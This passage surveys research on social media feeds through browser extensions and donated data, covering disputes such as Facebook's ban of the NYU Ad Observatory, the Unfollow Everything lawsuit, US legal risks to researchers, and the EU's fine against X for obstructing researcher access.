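The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's blog post gives three reasons to expect larger effects if a platform adopted one of these rankings. The change would reach phones. People who became less hostile would share less hostile material with others. And journalists, politicians and other prominent users would have a reason to write more constructively, because constructive posts would reach more people.

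The argument about phones is the strongest, though doubling the exposure would not necessarily double the effect. The toxicity trial somewhat supports the argument about sharing, since people who saw fewer toxic posts wrote less toxic ones. The argument about incentives is the most uncertain, because writers could keep the same attacks and add phrases that the scoring software rates highly. A platform-wide change would also expose more users to the drawbacks, including the worse experience that people reported with *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*, and some users might leave for sites that had not changed.

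Members of the team are now building tools for Bluesky, where they don't need an extension and can reach people on their phones. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that by the end of August, more than 60,000 people were using MySky, a Bluesky feed that favors constructive posts. That is more than six times the number of people the 2024 trial analyzed. But these people chose the feed, so a simple comparison with other Bluesky users could not show whether MySky had made them less hostile.

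## The NYU Ad Observatory and other studies from donated data

The extensions in the 2024 experiments changed volunteers' feeds. An extension can also record a feed without changing it. This is live capture, one of the two main ways to collect donated data. In the other, a volunteer asks the platform for a file of the data it holds about them, removes private details and passes on the rest.

Live capture causes more conflict with platforms because the tool collects data from their pages without their permission. The best-known conflict involved the Ad Observatory, a project at New York University (NYU).

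### Recording political ads on Facebook

Facebook's public Ad Library showed which political ads had run, but not how advertisers had chosen their audiences. Laura Edelson, then a doctoral candidate in computer science, and Damon McCoy, an associate professor, tried to find this out. They launched the NYU Ad Observatory in September 2020, two months before the US presidential election, with more than 6,500 volunteers, according to the news report *Facebook disabled NYU researchers' accounts over alleged terms violation* (2021).

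Their extension, Ad Observer, copied the ads each volunteer saw, the advertiser's name, and Facebook's answer to "Why am I seeing this ad?" If a campaign aimed an ad about gun rights at people interested in hunting, the library would show the ad, and a volunteer's record could add why they saw it. The team combined the two sources and published the trends on a website that anyone could search.

In a statement published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Edelson said that the team's research had uncovered flaws in the Ad Library and misinformation in political ads, including ads that encouraged distrust of elections. The volunteers' data show much less about Facebook's ranking, because who sees an ad depends on both the audience the advertiser chose and the people Facebook's system picked from within it.

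### Facebook's privacy argument

Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts on August 3, 2021. Clark (2021) gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, writing that Facebook had warned the team before the launch that the extension would break its terms of service, and in October 2020 had given it 45 days to stop. In a comment quoted by Flux (2021), Edelson said the ban came hours after the team told Facebook it was studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove retaliation, because the dispute was already a year old.

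According to Clark, the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected usernames, ads, links to profiles and targeting explanations, some of which were not public. Clark said it also collected data about people who had never installed it. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, disagreed, having reviewed the extension before recommending it. Geek News Central's *FTC Pushes Back Against Facebook's Removal of NYC Ad Observatory* (2021) reports Mozilla's finding that the extension collected no personal posts or information about friends and built no profiles of its users.

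Both accounts could be true if the people who had not consented were advertisers, who also have names and profiles on Facebook. Their claim to privacy would be weak, because political advertisers pay to be seen. But a carelessly written extension could copy the names of friends who commented on an ad, so an outside review like Mozilla's is a sensible precaution.

The ban did little to protect privacy. The Markup, a news organization that ran a similar project, pointed out that Facebook left the extension working. Facebook closed the researchers' personal accounts, which cut them off from its public research tools. More than two dozen other researchers and journalists who relied on the team's access also lost it, including a group measuring vaccine misinformation.

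Clark also wrote that Facebook had acted in line with its privacy program under a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order, which the agency had strengthened after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Two days later, in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau called any suggestion that the order required the ban "inaccurate" (Levine, 2021). Levine said that Facebook was free to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook had already conceded that the order did not require the ban, according to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*. The company had clarified that the researchers violated its own privacy terms, which it had written in response to the order. Levine added that the FTC does not resolve individual disputes of this kind, and the letter did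 not require Facebook to restore the accounts.

Facebook had offered the team its own data on how advertisers targeted ads during the 2020 election. Clark said, plausibly, that this data set was more comprehensive than the volunteers' records, but the researchers declined it. Volunteers' records can help researchers find what a company has left out of its data, which they cannot do with the company's data alone. In December 2019, days before a general election, almost half of the British ads in the Ad Library disappeared because of a bug, according to AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group that had its own dispute with Facebook.

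### AlgorithmWatch's Instagram project

In March 2020 AlgorithmWatch released a browser add-on that recorded volunteers' Instagram feeds. About 1,500 people installed it over 14 months. Kayser-Bril's *Undress or fail* describes an early study that used only 26 of them. Those volunteers followed 37 professionals from 12 countries who used Instagram to win clients, mostly in food, travel, fitness, fashion and beauty. The add-on opened Instagram at regular intervals and noted which posts appeared at the top.

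The team also collected the posts that the 37 professionals had published, so it knew what Instagram could have shown in this part of the feed. Researchers who rely on donated data rarely know this. Software found women in bikinis or underwear, or bare-chested men, in 362 of the 1,737 posts (21%). Such posts made up 30% of the posts from these accounts that appeared in the volunteers' feeds. Posts with women in bikinis or underwear were 54% more likely to appear, and posts with bare-chested men were 28% more likely. Pictures of food or landscapes were about 60% less likely to appear.

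This is reasonable evidence that the volunteers did not see a neutral sample of the professionals' posts. It doesn't show that Instagram specifically selected for bare skin, because a system that promotes whatever draws likes would produce the same pattern if people like photos showing bare skin more. Facebook called the research flawed and said that it ranks posts by users' interests, not "arbitrary factors like the presence of swimwear". In reply, Kayser-Bril cited a 2015 Facebook patent that lists a person's "state of undress" among the features that could help predict engagement, though companies patent many methods they never use.

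In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke the company's ban on automated data collection, and that it would move to "more formal engagement" unless the group resolved the problem. Facebook also cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, because the add-on collected pictures posted by people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch answered that its server deleted such data on arrival. This is a good but incomplete safeguard, since the pictures had already left volunteers' computers.

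AlgorithmWatch closed the project on July 13, 2021, and deleted its data, saying it could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. A Facebook spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation, "We did not threaten to sue them." The dispute never reached a court, so no judge decided whether people may share a record of their own feeds. The Digital Services Act has since given researchers in the EU a separate legal route to platform data.

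### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

Mozilla's extension, RegretsReporter, first gathered reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching, and Mozilla published findings from 37,380 users in July 2021. Mozilla then ran an experiment with volunteers to test whether YouTube stops recommending a kind of video when a viewer asks it to.

The new version of the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned each participant to one of six groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals, such as "dislike". In the fifth, the button did nothing, and the sixth had no button. Between December 2021 and June 2022, the extension recorded nearly 568 million recommendations to 22,722 people. Only 6,147 of them rejected a video, roughly a third of those who had the button.

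Research assistants then compared rejected videos with later recommendations and marked a recommendation as bad if the two were too similar. The table uses figures from Mozilla's *Does this button work?* to show how many bad recommendations each signal prevented, compared with the button that did nothing.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented | Left out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
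| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

Similar videos were uncommon even when the button did nothing. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* puts the overall rate for people in that group at about 2.3%, or 23 in every 1,000 pairs of a rejected video and a later recommendation. If the strongest signal cut that rate by 43%, about 13 would remain. This is only a rough estimate, because the reductions in the table come from pairs that the assistants had checked, which included an unusually large number of likely matches.

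Mozilla concluded that the controls were inadequate. YouTube objected that the method ignored how the controls work, according to the press report *The 'You' in YouTube matters very little*. The objection has some force for "Don't recommend channel", which applies to one channel and reduced that channel's share of recommendations from about 0.4% to 0.1%. The button hasn't failed if a similar video appears from a different channel. The objection is weaker for "not interested", because viewers aren't told that it will change so little.

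The extension's button also increased how often people gave feedback, from 37 to 80 times per 1,000 videos watched. That difference was not statistically significant because a few people clicked far more than everyone else, but a similar difference was significant once Mozilla excluded those few people.

### A permanent panel

Each of these teams recruited its own volunteers and built its own software. Northeastern University's National Internet Observatory is trying to spare researchers that work. Stening's *David Lazer Discusses National Internet Observatory Project* reported a $15.7 million grant from the US National Science Foundation and a plan to follow tens of thousands of people. According to the observatory's *For Researchers*, about 10,000 people have taken part since November 2022, with 2,000 to 3,000 active at a time.

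Academics can apply to the National Internet Observatory for records of the web pages participants visited, how long they stayed, and what Google and Bing showed them. The observatory's *Beyond APIs* (2026) also describes records of their conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini. The observatory collects data from phones too, but as of May 2026 it had not released its data on phone apps and social media. Researchers must complete ethics training, their universities must sign an agreement, and the data stay on Northeastern's computers. These rules protect participants but make outside researchers depend on the observatory for access.

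*GESIS Surf* (2026) describes an open-source alternative for teams that want to run their own panels. Its extension applies website-specific privacy rules on the participant's computer before sending any data. AlgorithmWatch's add-on filtered data only after it had arrived.

### From a platform's file to a researcher's data set

People in the EU have a right under the GDPR to obtain the data that a company holds about them, and the Digital Markets Act adds a stronger portability duty for the largest platforms. Researchers can build on these rights without running any software on the platform's pages. Boeschoten, de Schipper and colleagues (2023), in *Port*, introduced an open-source tool that guides volunteers through the process. A study of TikTok viewing might use it as follows:

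1. A volunteer requests a file from TikTok and waits for the company to prepare it.
2. The volunteer downloads the file and opens it in Port, which runs on the volunteer's own device.
3. A program written by the researchers extracts what the study needs, such as the time and link of each video watched, and leaves out the private messages.
4. Port displays the extracted records, and the volunteer can search them and delete any entry.
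5. The volunteer agrees to donate or declines. Only after agreement do the remaining records go to the researchers.
6. The researchers follow the links to find out what the videos contained. Some videos may have disappeared by then.

These files cover past activity on every device, including phones, but how far back they go depends on the company. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, a study of German internet users in 2024 and 2025, reports that TikTok typically supplied three months of viewing history and Instagram only seven days. Facebook changed the structure of its files during the study, which ruined an unknown number of donations. *How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026) found that asking for a longer period makes more people drop out, largely because they have to wait longer for the file.

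In the first round of the German study, 40 of 297 donors deleted at least one entry, mostly comments, searches and the names of accounts they followed. Nobody deleted any TikTok viewing history, perhaps because a list of times and links reveals little at a glance. Donors who deleted something often removed most of the entries in that category, and they were younger than the other donors.

Stripping out private details can also remove what a study needs. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that keeps only the timing and length of messages. This is enough to measure whether both sides of a conversation contribute equally, but not whether a message is kind or hostile. The paper's own system, CANDOR, lets participants choose which platforms, types of data and periods to share, and keeps more of the content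 in protected storage. For research on feeds, a list of links is often enough, because researchers can look up public posts themselves.

### Who donates

Most people who receive a request for their files never complete a donation. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, followed German Facebook users through each step:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
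| Asked to do an extra task, not yet described | 1,092 |
| Went on to the task | 913 |
| Willing to donate Facebook data | 725 |
| Donated at least one usable file | 345 |

Fewer than half of the people willing to donate their data succeeded. Of the 41 who explained why they had not, 83% mentioned technical problems. The success rate is probably optimistic, because everyone in the sample had already let the survey company track at least one of their devices. In the German study of four platforms, 12.8% of participants donated in the first round, and they were paid €5 plus €3 for each additional platform. About two-thirds of those donors did not donate again six months later.

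Dropout would matter less if donors resembled everyone else. Keusch and colleagues found that people who trusted researchers were more likely to donate their data, but that among those willing to donate, people who trusted Facebook were less likely to succeed in doing so. Donors and others did not differ in how often they used Facebook. This is reassuring for studies of usage, but it is little evidence of what appeared in their feeds.

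Donated data can be misleading when donors differ from other users. Suppose researchers want to know how much of the average feed is political on a platform with 1,000 users, and that people who follow politics closely are more willing to donate their data.

| Group | Users | Political share of feed | Share who donate | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 800 | 10% | 5% | 40 |
| Political enthusiasts | 200 | 30% | 20% | 40 |

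The true average is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. Enthusiasts make up a fifth of users but half of the donors, so the average among donors is 20%. Recruiting ten times as many people would not help if each group kept donating at the same rate as before. The researchers could correct the error by weighting each group by its share of users, but they would need to know which donors were enthusiasts and how many enthusiasts the platform had. They would also have to assume that the casual users who donated had feeds like those of the casual users who refused. For a study of YouTube published on Norden's website, Danish researchers set quotas for age, gender and education and obtained data from 1,063 people. Such quotas would not correct the error in the example, because enthusiasts and casual users could be the same age and equally educated.

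Comparisons between groups can stay accurate despite this bias. In the example, enthusiasts' feeds are 20 percentage points more political than casual users' feeds, both among donors and on the whole platform. Ernesto de León and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data. They invited about 4,600 people from a representative Dutch sample to donate, and 500 did. Bruns (2026), in *How Representative Are Data Donations?*, a set of notes on de León's conference talk, reports that donors were older, better educated, more skilled with technology and more trusting of science. Most relationships between people's traits and their online activity were still similar in the two groups, though some correlations changed direction. Donated data therefore seem safer for studying how one thing varies with another than for estimating what the average user sees.

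### The platform's choices and the user's

Even if donors were perfectly representative, a record of what they saw wouldn't show on its own why they saw it. *Data Donation*, from NORC, a research organization in Chicago, summarizes an analysis of files from TikTok, Facebook and Instagram in which 10% of users saw about half of all the gambling content. This concentration is useful to know about for anyone concerned about gambling, but it has several possible explanations. Those users may have searched for betting tips and followed bookmakers, or the platforms may have shown them gambling posts after they lingered on one. They may also have been heavy users, who would see more of everything.

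Tests with fake accounts avoid this problem. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) uses them in TikTok's phone app to study how much control users have over their feed. Earlier audits had mostly used the website. But automated accounts behave artificially and lack the variety of real users, according to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025).

Some teams therefore combine donated data with automated accounts. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) describes earlier work that used donated TikTok histories and automated accounts to measure how much of a feed is "exploitation" (videos that match a user's known interests) and how much is "exploration" (videos that try out new topics). An account that has shown no interests can serve as a baseline. If a tenth of its videos are about cooking, compared with a third of a keen cook's, the difference is a rough measure of personalization,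 but it doesn't show which of the cook's actions TikTok responded to.

Mozilla's experiment came closer to answering that kind of question. Volunteers watched YouTube as usual, and when they pressed the button, it sent YouTube a randomly assigned signal. The volunteers were still unusual, but this did not favor one signal over another. However, the method works only for signals that an extension can send or withhold, and an extension can't randomly assign which videos people want to watch.

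## Unfollow Everything and the law in the United States

Facebook's disputes with the NYU researchers and AlgorithmWatch ended without a court deciding whether their extensions were legal. In May 2024, Ethan Zuckerman sued Meta for a ruling on whether his own extension was legal before he released it. The judge dismissed the case as premature. Developers therefore have to estimate their legal risks from other cases, most of which involve companies that collect data for profit.

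### Barclay's extension

In 2020 Louis Barclay, a software developer in the UK, unfollowed every friend, group and page he had on Facebook. Unlike unfriending, unfollowing keeps two people connected and able to visit each other's profiles, but the unfollowed person's posts no longer appear in the feed. This left Barclay's feed empty, and he wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Facebook banned me for life because I help people use it less* that his Facebook addiction became manageable overnight.

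Facebook makes people unfollow accounts one at a time, so in July 2020 Barclay released Unfollow Everything, a free Chrome extension that automated the process. Thousands of people installed it. Researchers at the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland began using it to study how the feed affects people's happiness and the time they spend on Facebook.

A year later, Facebook's lawyers sent Barclay a letter. According to the complaint in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), they objected that the extension automated actions on Facebook and gave Barclay 48 hours to respond. Facebook permanently closed his accounts and demanded that he never again build a tool that interacts with its products. According to a second letter, he could ask for his accounts back if he signed an agreement to pay at least $30,000 for any breach. Barclay refused to sign but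 had already withdrawn the extension. He expected a lawsuit to take place in the UK, where he would have had to pay Facebook's legal costs if he lost.

### Zuckerman's design

Zuckerman wanted to rebuild the extension and finish the research. His design for Unfollow Everything 2.0 worked as follows:

1. The user logs in to Facebook and starts the extension, which makes the browser retrieve the user's list of friends, groups and pages.
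2. The extension saves an encrypted copy of the list on the user's computer, so that the user can reverse the process.
3. The browser sends Facebook a request to unfollow each account, with pauses to avoid burdening its servers.
4. The user leaves the feed empty or follows a chosen few accounts again.

In Zuckerman's study, volunteers would have had their feeds switched off and on in alternate weeks. The extension would have measured how long they spent on Facebook and how many different accounts they saw posts from, without sending him any names or posts. He predicted that without a feed, people would spend less time on Facebook, feel more in control, be no less satisfied and see posts from fewer friends.

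### A little-used part of Section 230

Zuckerman relied on Section 230(c)(2)(B), which protects those who give others "the technical means to restrict access to" objectionable material, rather than on the familiar part of Section 230 that shields platforms. Techdirt's *Was There A Trojan Horse Hidden In Section 230 All Along* (2024) observed that people almost never mention (c)(2)(B), let alone test it in court.

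The provision covers any provider or user of an "interactive computer service", a term that includes makers of filtering software, and lets the provider or user judge what is objectionable. Zuckerman argued that his extension was a filter, and that people who dislike the newsfeed, or the order of its posts, find it objectionable. If he was right, Meta could not hold him liable in a civil suit for breaking its terms of service or the computer-access laws.

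EFF, a digital rights group, and two other organizations supported him in a joint brief. They pointed out that Section 230 declares a policy of encouraging technology that maximizes users' control over what they receive. Before the law passed, Representative Chris Cox, who co-wrote it, spoke of technology that would help people "tailor what we see to our own tastes".

The weakest step is the claim about objectionable material. Someone who unfollows 500 friends to save time may not object to anything those friends wrote. Courts have given filter makers broad but not unlimited freedom to decide what to block. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, protected an antivirus company that had blocked another firm's software. In 2019 it ruled that the provision does not protect a company that blocks a competitor's product to stifle competition.

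Techdirt (2024) quotes Meta's main replies:

- **Section 230 does not cancel a contract.** Zuckerman had agreed to Facebook's terms, which ban automated access. Techdirt answers that Meta itself has used Section 230 to defeat users' contract claims over moderation. That makes Meta inconsistent but not necessarily wrong, since the Ninth Circuit has let some claims over specific promises go ahead.
- **Zuckerman was not a provider.** This hardly matters, because the law protects users too.
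- **The extension would restrict the "availability" of posts, not "access" to them.** Techdirt calls the distinction meaningless, but it has some basis in the text. The neighboring provision, on platforms' own moderation, mentions both words, while this one mentions only access. People who unfollow a friend can also still read the friend's posts on the friend's profile. However, people can get around most filters by switching them off, so Meta's reading would leave the provision with little to protect.

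Meta also suggested that Zuckerman use its approved research tools. Those tools supply data, which would not have let him switch off anyone's feed.

Even a complete victory for Zuckerman would have had limits. Goldman, a law professor, asked in *Attempt to Weaponize Section 230(c)(2)(B) Fails on Ripeness Grounds* what it would accomplish if Facebook could still block the extension by technical means. Zuckerman asked the court only to stop Meta from suing, so Goldman's description of the suit as an attempt to create a mandatory right of access for outside apps overstates it. Zuckerman's theory would also help some kinds of middleware much more than others, because an extension that hides hostile posts restricts access to them, while one that only records ads, as the NYU extension did, doesn't restrict access to anything.

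### Why the court did not decide

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley dismissed the case in November 2024. US federal courts may decide only actual disputes, and Corley (2024) explained in *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that this one was not yet concrete because it had to be about a specific tool. Zuckerman had only pseudocode, an outline written before the real code, so nobody could be sure how the finished extension would interact with Facebook.

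Meta had also never contacted Zuckerman about the extension. He argued that its threats against Barclay and others gave him good reason to expect a lawsuit, but Corley ruled that threats against people with no connection to him were not enough. Zuckerman cited patent cases in which courts had ruled before a product went on sale. Corley replied that merely making a patented product can be illegal, but Zuckerman had identified no law against writing the extension's code.

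Writing the missing code is the easier step, since Zuckerman expected it to take his team about six weeks. Getting Meta to take a position is riskier, because a developer may have to provoke a letter like the one that made Barclay give up. Sending Meta the finished code and asking whether it objects would be safer than releasing the extension first, but Corley did not say how much contact would be enough.

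Corley left Zuckerman free to sue again. Ramya Krishnan, who argued the case for him, said in a Knight First Amendment Institute statement that the team looked forward to a court considering the Section 230 argument later. The institute's page on *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* now lists the case as concluded, with the dismissal as the last event.

### Breach of contract

A platform's simplest claim is that the developer broke its terms of service. California law governs Meta's terms and requires the company to show a valid contract, its own performance, a breach and resulting harm. The terms forbid automated data collection and helping others break the terms. Zuckerman argued that he would not breach them because only the extension's users would be logged in, but the ban on helping others weakens that argument. A platform can also sue a developer for interfering with its contracts with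 users.

The closest precedent involves BrandTotal, an advertising consultancy. It gave people points toward gift cards for installing UpVoice, an extension that reported the ads they saw on Facebook and other sites. In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. BrandTotal Ltd. et al* (2022), federal magistrate judge Joseph Spero upheld Meta's ban on automated collection. BrandTotal argued that the ban violated free speech, but Spero disagreed because people could still discuss the ads they had seen. BrandTotal also cited Facebook's treatment of the NYU researchers and the FTC's criticism of it. Spero replied that BrandTotal had identified no legal authority that would void the terms even for the researchers. Meta was entitled to judgment for breach of contract, according to MLex's *BrandTotal breached Facebook's terms, violated federal law, US magistrate judge finds* (2022).

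Users' consent therefore does not defeat a contract claim, and a public-interest purpose may not either. Spero wanted evidence that a legislature or court had already declared a public policy strong enough to override the contract. Zuckerman had a somewhat better argument than BrandTotal because he could point to the policy on user control in Section 230. A judge would still have to decide that this policy outweighs Meta's interest in enforcing its terms.

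Some bulk scrapers have had more success in court. According to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scraping Public Data*, Judge Edward Chen ruled in January 2024 that Bright Data, a data-collection company, had not breached Meta's terms because it had scraped only public pages, without logging in. An extension that studies personal feeds cannot do this, because Facebook shows those feeds only to logged-in users. Contract law may therefore restrict a volunteer who records a single feed more than a company that copies millions of public posts.

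Platforms sometimes lose these cases against researchers. McCarthy, in *Facebook Makes Some Progress Against a Scraper*, notes that in March 2024 a judge dismissed X's contract and computer-access claims against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published research critical of X. But few researchers can afford to defend themselves long enough to win.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

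The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. A platform that sues under its information-access provision must show that someone intentionally accessed its computers without authorization, or exceeded their authorization, and obtained information. It must usually also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the cost of investigating the access. Meta often adds a claim under a similar California law.

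In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police sergeant did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when he looked up a license plate in a police database for money. He was allowed to use the database, even though his reason was improper. The ruling makes it hard to treat breaking a platform's rules on data use as hacking if the user is allowed to access the data.

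The Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a case about a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles. The court found that collecting data open to anyone is probably not unauthorized access. HiQ later lost on LinkedIn's contract claims, according to *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta* (2024).

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is more threatening to middleware. Power let people manage several social media accounts in one place, and its users had given it permission to enter their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power got around the block. The Ninth Circuit ruled that breaking Facebook's terms did not by itself violate the CFAA, but that continuing to access Facebook after the letter did, even with users' permission. The letter Barclay received warned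 that any further activity on Facebook or Instagram would count as unauthorized access.

Power connected to Facebook from its own computers, while an extension works through the user's browser. BrandTotal used several methods, so its case shows how much the technical details can matter. Courthouse News reported these results under the CFAA:

| How BrandTotal collected data | Result |
|---|---|
| Older programs that actively collected data while users were logged in, after Meta revoked permission | Violation |
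| Fake accounts that opened password-protected pages | Violation |
| The 2021 version of UpVoice, which only logged what Facebook sent the user | Meta lost |
| Pages that anyone could open without a password | Meta lost |

The older versions of UpVoice made users' browsers request extra information from Facebook. By that standard, an extension that reorders or records the posts already on a page is fairly safe. It is riskier if it scrolls ahead in the background to fetch more posts, as Piccardi and colleagues suggested in their guide. Unfollow Everything 2.0 would be riskier still once Meta had objected, because it works by sending requests, even though it would collect less data than many passive extensions.

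Zuckerman's lawyers answered that each request would be one the user could make by hand, and that the extension would act only as the user's agent. That argument fits *Van Buren* but is hard to reconcile with the rulings against Power and BrandTotal, which both had their users' consent. Spero's ruling does not bind other judges, so a later court could still rule differently.

### Copyright and anti-circumvention

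To win a copyright claim, a platform must show that it owns the copyright in what the developer copied and that no license or exception, such as fair use, allowed the copying. Users usually keep the copyright in their posts and give the platform only a license, so the platform's own claim would probably have to concern its page design or code. A browser must copy a page to display it, and an extension that rearranges that copy for one person adds little to that copying. Researchers who store other people's photos on a server take a larger risk, and a company that stores millions of them takes an even larger one.

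Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act creates a separate risk. It bans bypassing a technical barrier that controls access to a copyrighted work and distributing tools designed mainly for that purpose. Zuckerman mentions in his blog post about the lawsuit, *Zuckerman vs. Meta Platforms*, that Keller thought the case raised issues under this law too.

In 2010, the Ninth Circuit ruled on a program that played the video game *World of Warcraft* automatically on players' own computers. It held that players who broke the game's rule against such programs were not infringing copyright, but that the program's maker was liable under Section 1201 for evading software that detected cheating. An extension that reads a page after the user logs in normally doesn't bypass any protection, but one that disguises itself to avoid detection might. Facebook's claim that the NYU extension evaded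 its detection systems could therefore have mattered in court. Section 230 would not have helped Zuckerman here, because it does not limit intellectual property law. It does not limit federal criminal law either, and the CFAA carries criminal penalties.

### The risk to users

People who install an extension have agreed to the platform's terms, and their browsers send the requests, so in principle the platform could sue them for breach of contract. It has little reason to, since closing their accounts is cheaper and faster. Losing an account can still be a serious harm. Barclay had used his Facebook account for more than 15 years, and it was his main way of keeping in touch with friends and family abroad.

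### Proposed protection for researchers

A safe harbor protects people from legal claims if they meet certain conditions. In 2025 Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, drafted one as an amendment to a bill on child sexual exploitation. Under the draft, *Establishing a Safe Harbor for Research on Platforms*, a platform could not sue people for collecting ads or publicly available posts for journalism or research, even if they broke its terms. The project would have to aim to inform the public, use the data only for that purpose and take reasonable steps to protect privacy. The draft mentions browser extensions and research accounts, and states that collecting data in this way is not, by itself, unauthorized access.

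The table shows how the draft would probably apply to American projects like those described so far.

| Project | Protection |
|---|---|
| Recording political ads, like the NYU extension | Yes |
| Recording Instagram feeds, like AlgorithmWatch's add-on | For public posts, but not for posts limited to followers |
| Reordering feeds on X for an experiment | For collecting public posts, but not for reordering them |
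| Emptying a feed, like Unfollow Everything | No, because the extension changes settings instead of collecting public data |

The draft would therefore help people observe feeds but not change them. Platforms could also still close researchers' accounts or block their tools, because the draft only stops lawsuits.

Meta objects to individual projects on the grounds that it already offers approved research tools and that outside tools threaten privacy. The same arguments can be made against safe harbors. Goldman raised a related concern about Zuckerman's lawsuit, saying that Zuckerman would surely behave ethically but that other researchers who used the same legal argument might create serious privacy and security risks.

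BrandTotal's record supports the concern. Spero found that for about four months, two of its products had sent users' Instagram login credentials to a company server used mainly for debugging. BrandTotal would not have qualified for the safe harbor, since it collected data for corporate clients, but a careless academic could make the same mistake. Under the draft, nobody would check a project in advance, so a court might not find its privacy measures inadequate until after the data had leaked. Requiring an outside security review first would reduce that risk. The argument about official research tools is weaker, because a company can withdraw them from its critics, as Facebook did with the NYU team.

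Coons has also proposed a broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025), with Bill Cassidy, a Republican from Louisiana. Researchers would submit proposals to the National Science Foundation, and platforms would have to support the projects it approved. Platforms would also have to describe their ranking systems and publish data on ads, moderation and viral posts. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026) adds that the bill would legally protect researchers who automatically collect public information, if they follow privacy rules.

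Supporters first circulated a draft of the bill in 2021, and Coons introduced the latest version on December 1, 2025. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and gained a second Republican cosponsor in January 2026. As of August, PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, listed no roll-call votes on it. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

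## The European Commission's decision against X on researcher access

Researchers in the European Union already have a legal right like the one Coons has proposed in the United States. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give them data, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine platforms that refuse. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. Of this, €40 million was for obstructing researchers, and the rest was for misleading users about what blue checkmarks mean and for keeping an inadequate archive of ads.

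The European Commission explains its reasoning in *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). The decision first became public in January 2026, when the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives, which regards the Act as censorship, released a partly redacted copy. The Commission published the decision some months later, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*.

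### Two routes to a platform's data

Paragraph 12 of Article 40 covers data that anyone can see on the platform. Paragraph 4 covers internal data and has a separate procedure.

| | Public data (paragraph 12) | Internal data (paragraph 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers with or without an institution | "Vetted" researchers at a research organization |
| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator |
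| In force | Since August 2023 for X | Fully since October 2025 |

On both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they need the data and protect it. Their research must also help people understand systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public security. A university team studying false election claims on X could qualify, but a marketing firm could not.

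The weakness of paragraph 12 is that companies decide who may study them. The Commission can punish wrongful refusals, but slowly. It sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024 and took another 17 months to reach a decision.

### From thousands of researchers to twelve

Before Elon Musk's takeover, Twitter gave thousands of academics free access to as many as 10 million posts a month. X closed that program in spring 2023, leaving researchers with its commercial API, which cost $100 a month for 10,000 posts or $5,000 for a million. The Commission cites a survey that documented more than a hundred halted or canceled research projects by that November. X said researchers could have asked for free access through a general email address for EU questions, but none of those the Commission interviewed had known this.

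X introduced an application form in November 2023. It received 143 applications by the end of the year and approved none of them until January 26, 2024. By May 8 it had approved 12 researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) gives the acceptance rate at that point as 4.7%.

X often rejected applicants on the grounds that they would not use the data "solely" for research on systemic risks in the EU. The Commission obtained X's internal records on four such rejections and found all four unjustified. In one case, X's staff had objected that the project concerned only misinformation and did not focus on a systemic risk in the EU. X later added that the researchers should have shown a link to its algorithms or other design features. The Commission answered that the Act also covers risks that arise from how people use a platform, and that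 "solely" limits what researchers do with the data, not the scope of their project. As Marsh and Seiling explain, a researcher could therefore collect posts about elections worldwide to learn how propagandists might target European ones.

X objected that the Commission had picked the four cases because they looked bad. The criticism is fair, since such a sample can't show how often X made mistakes. But the Commission listed 12 doubtful rejections in all, as many as X's total approvals, and some of X's rules would have excluded eligible people however carefully staff applied them. X turned down researchers outside the EU and told staff to reject applicants without a suitable organization behind them, although paragraph 12 contains neither condition.

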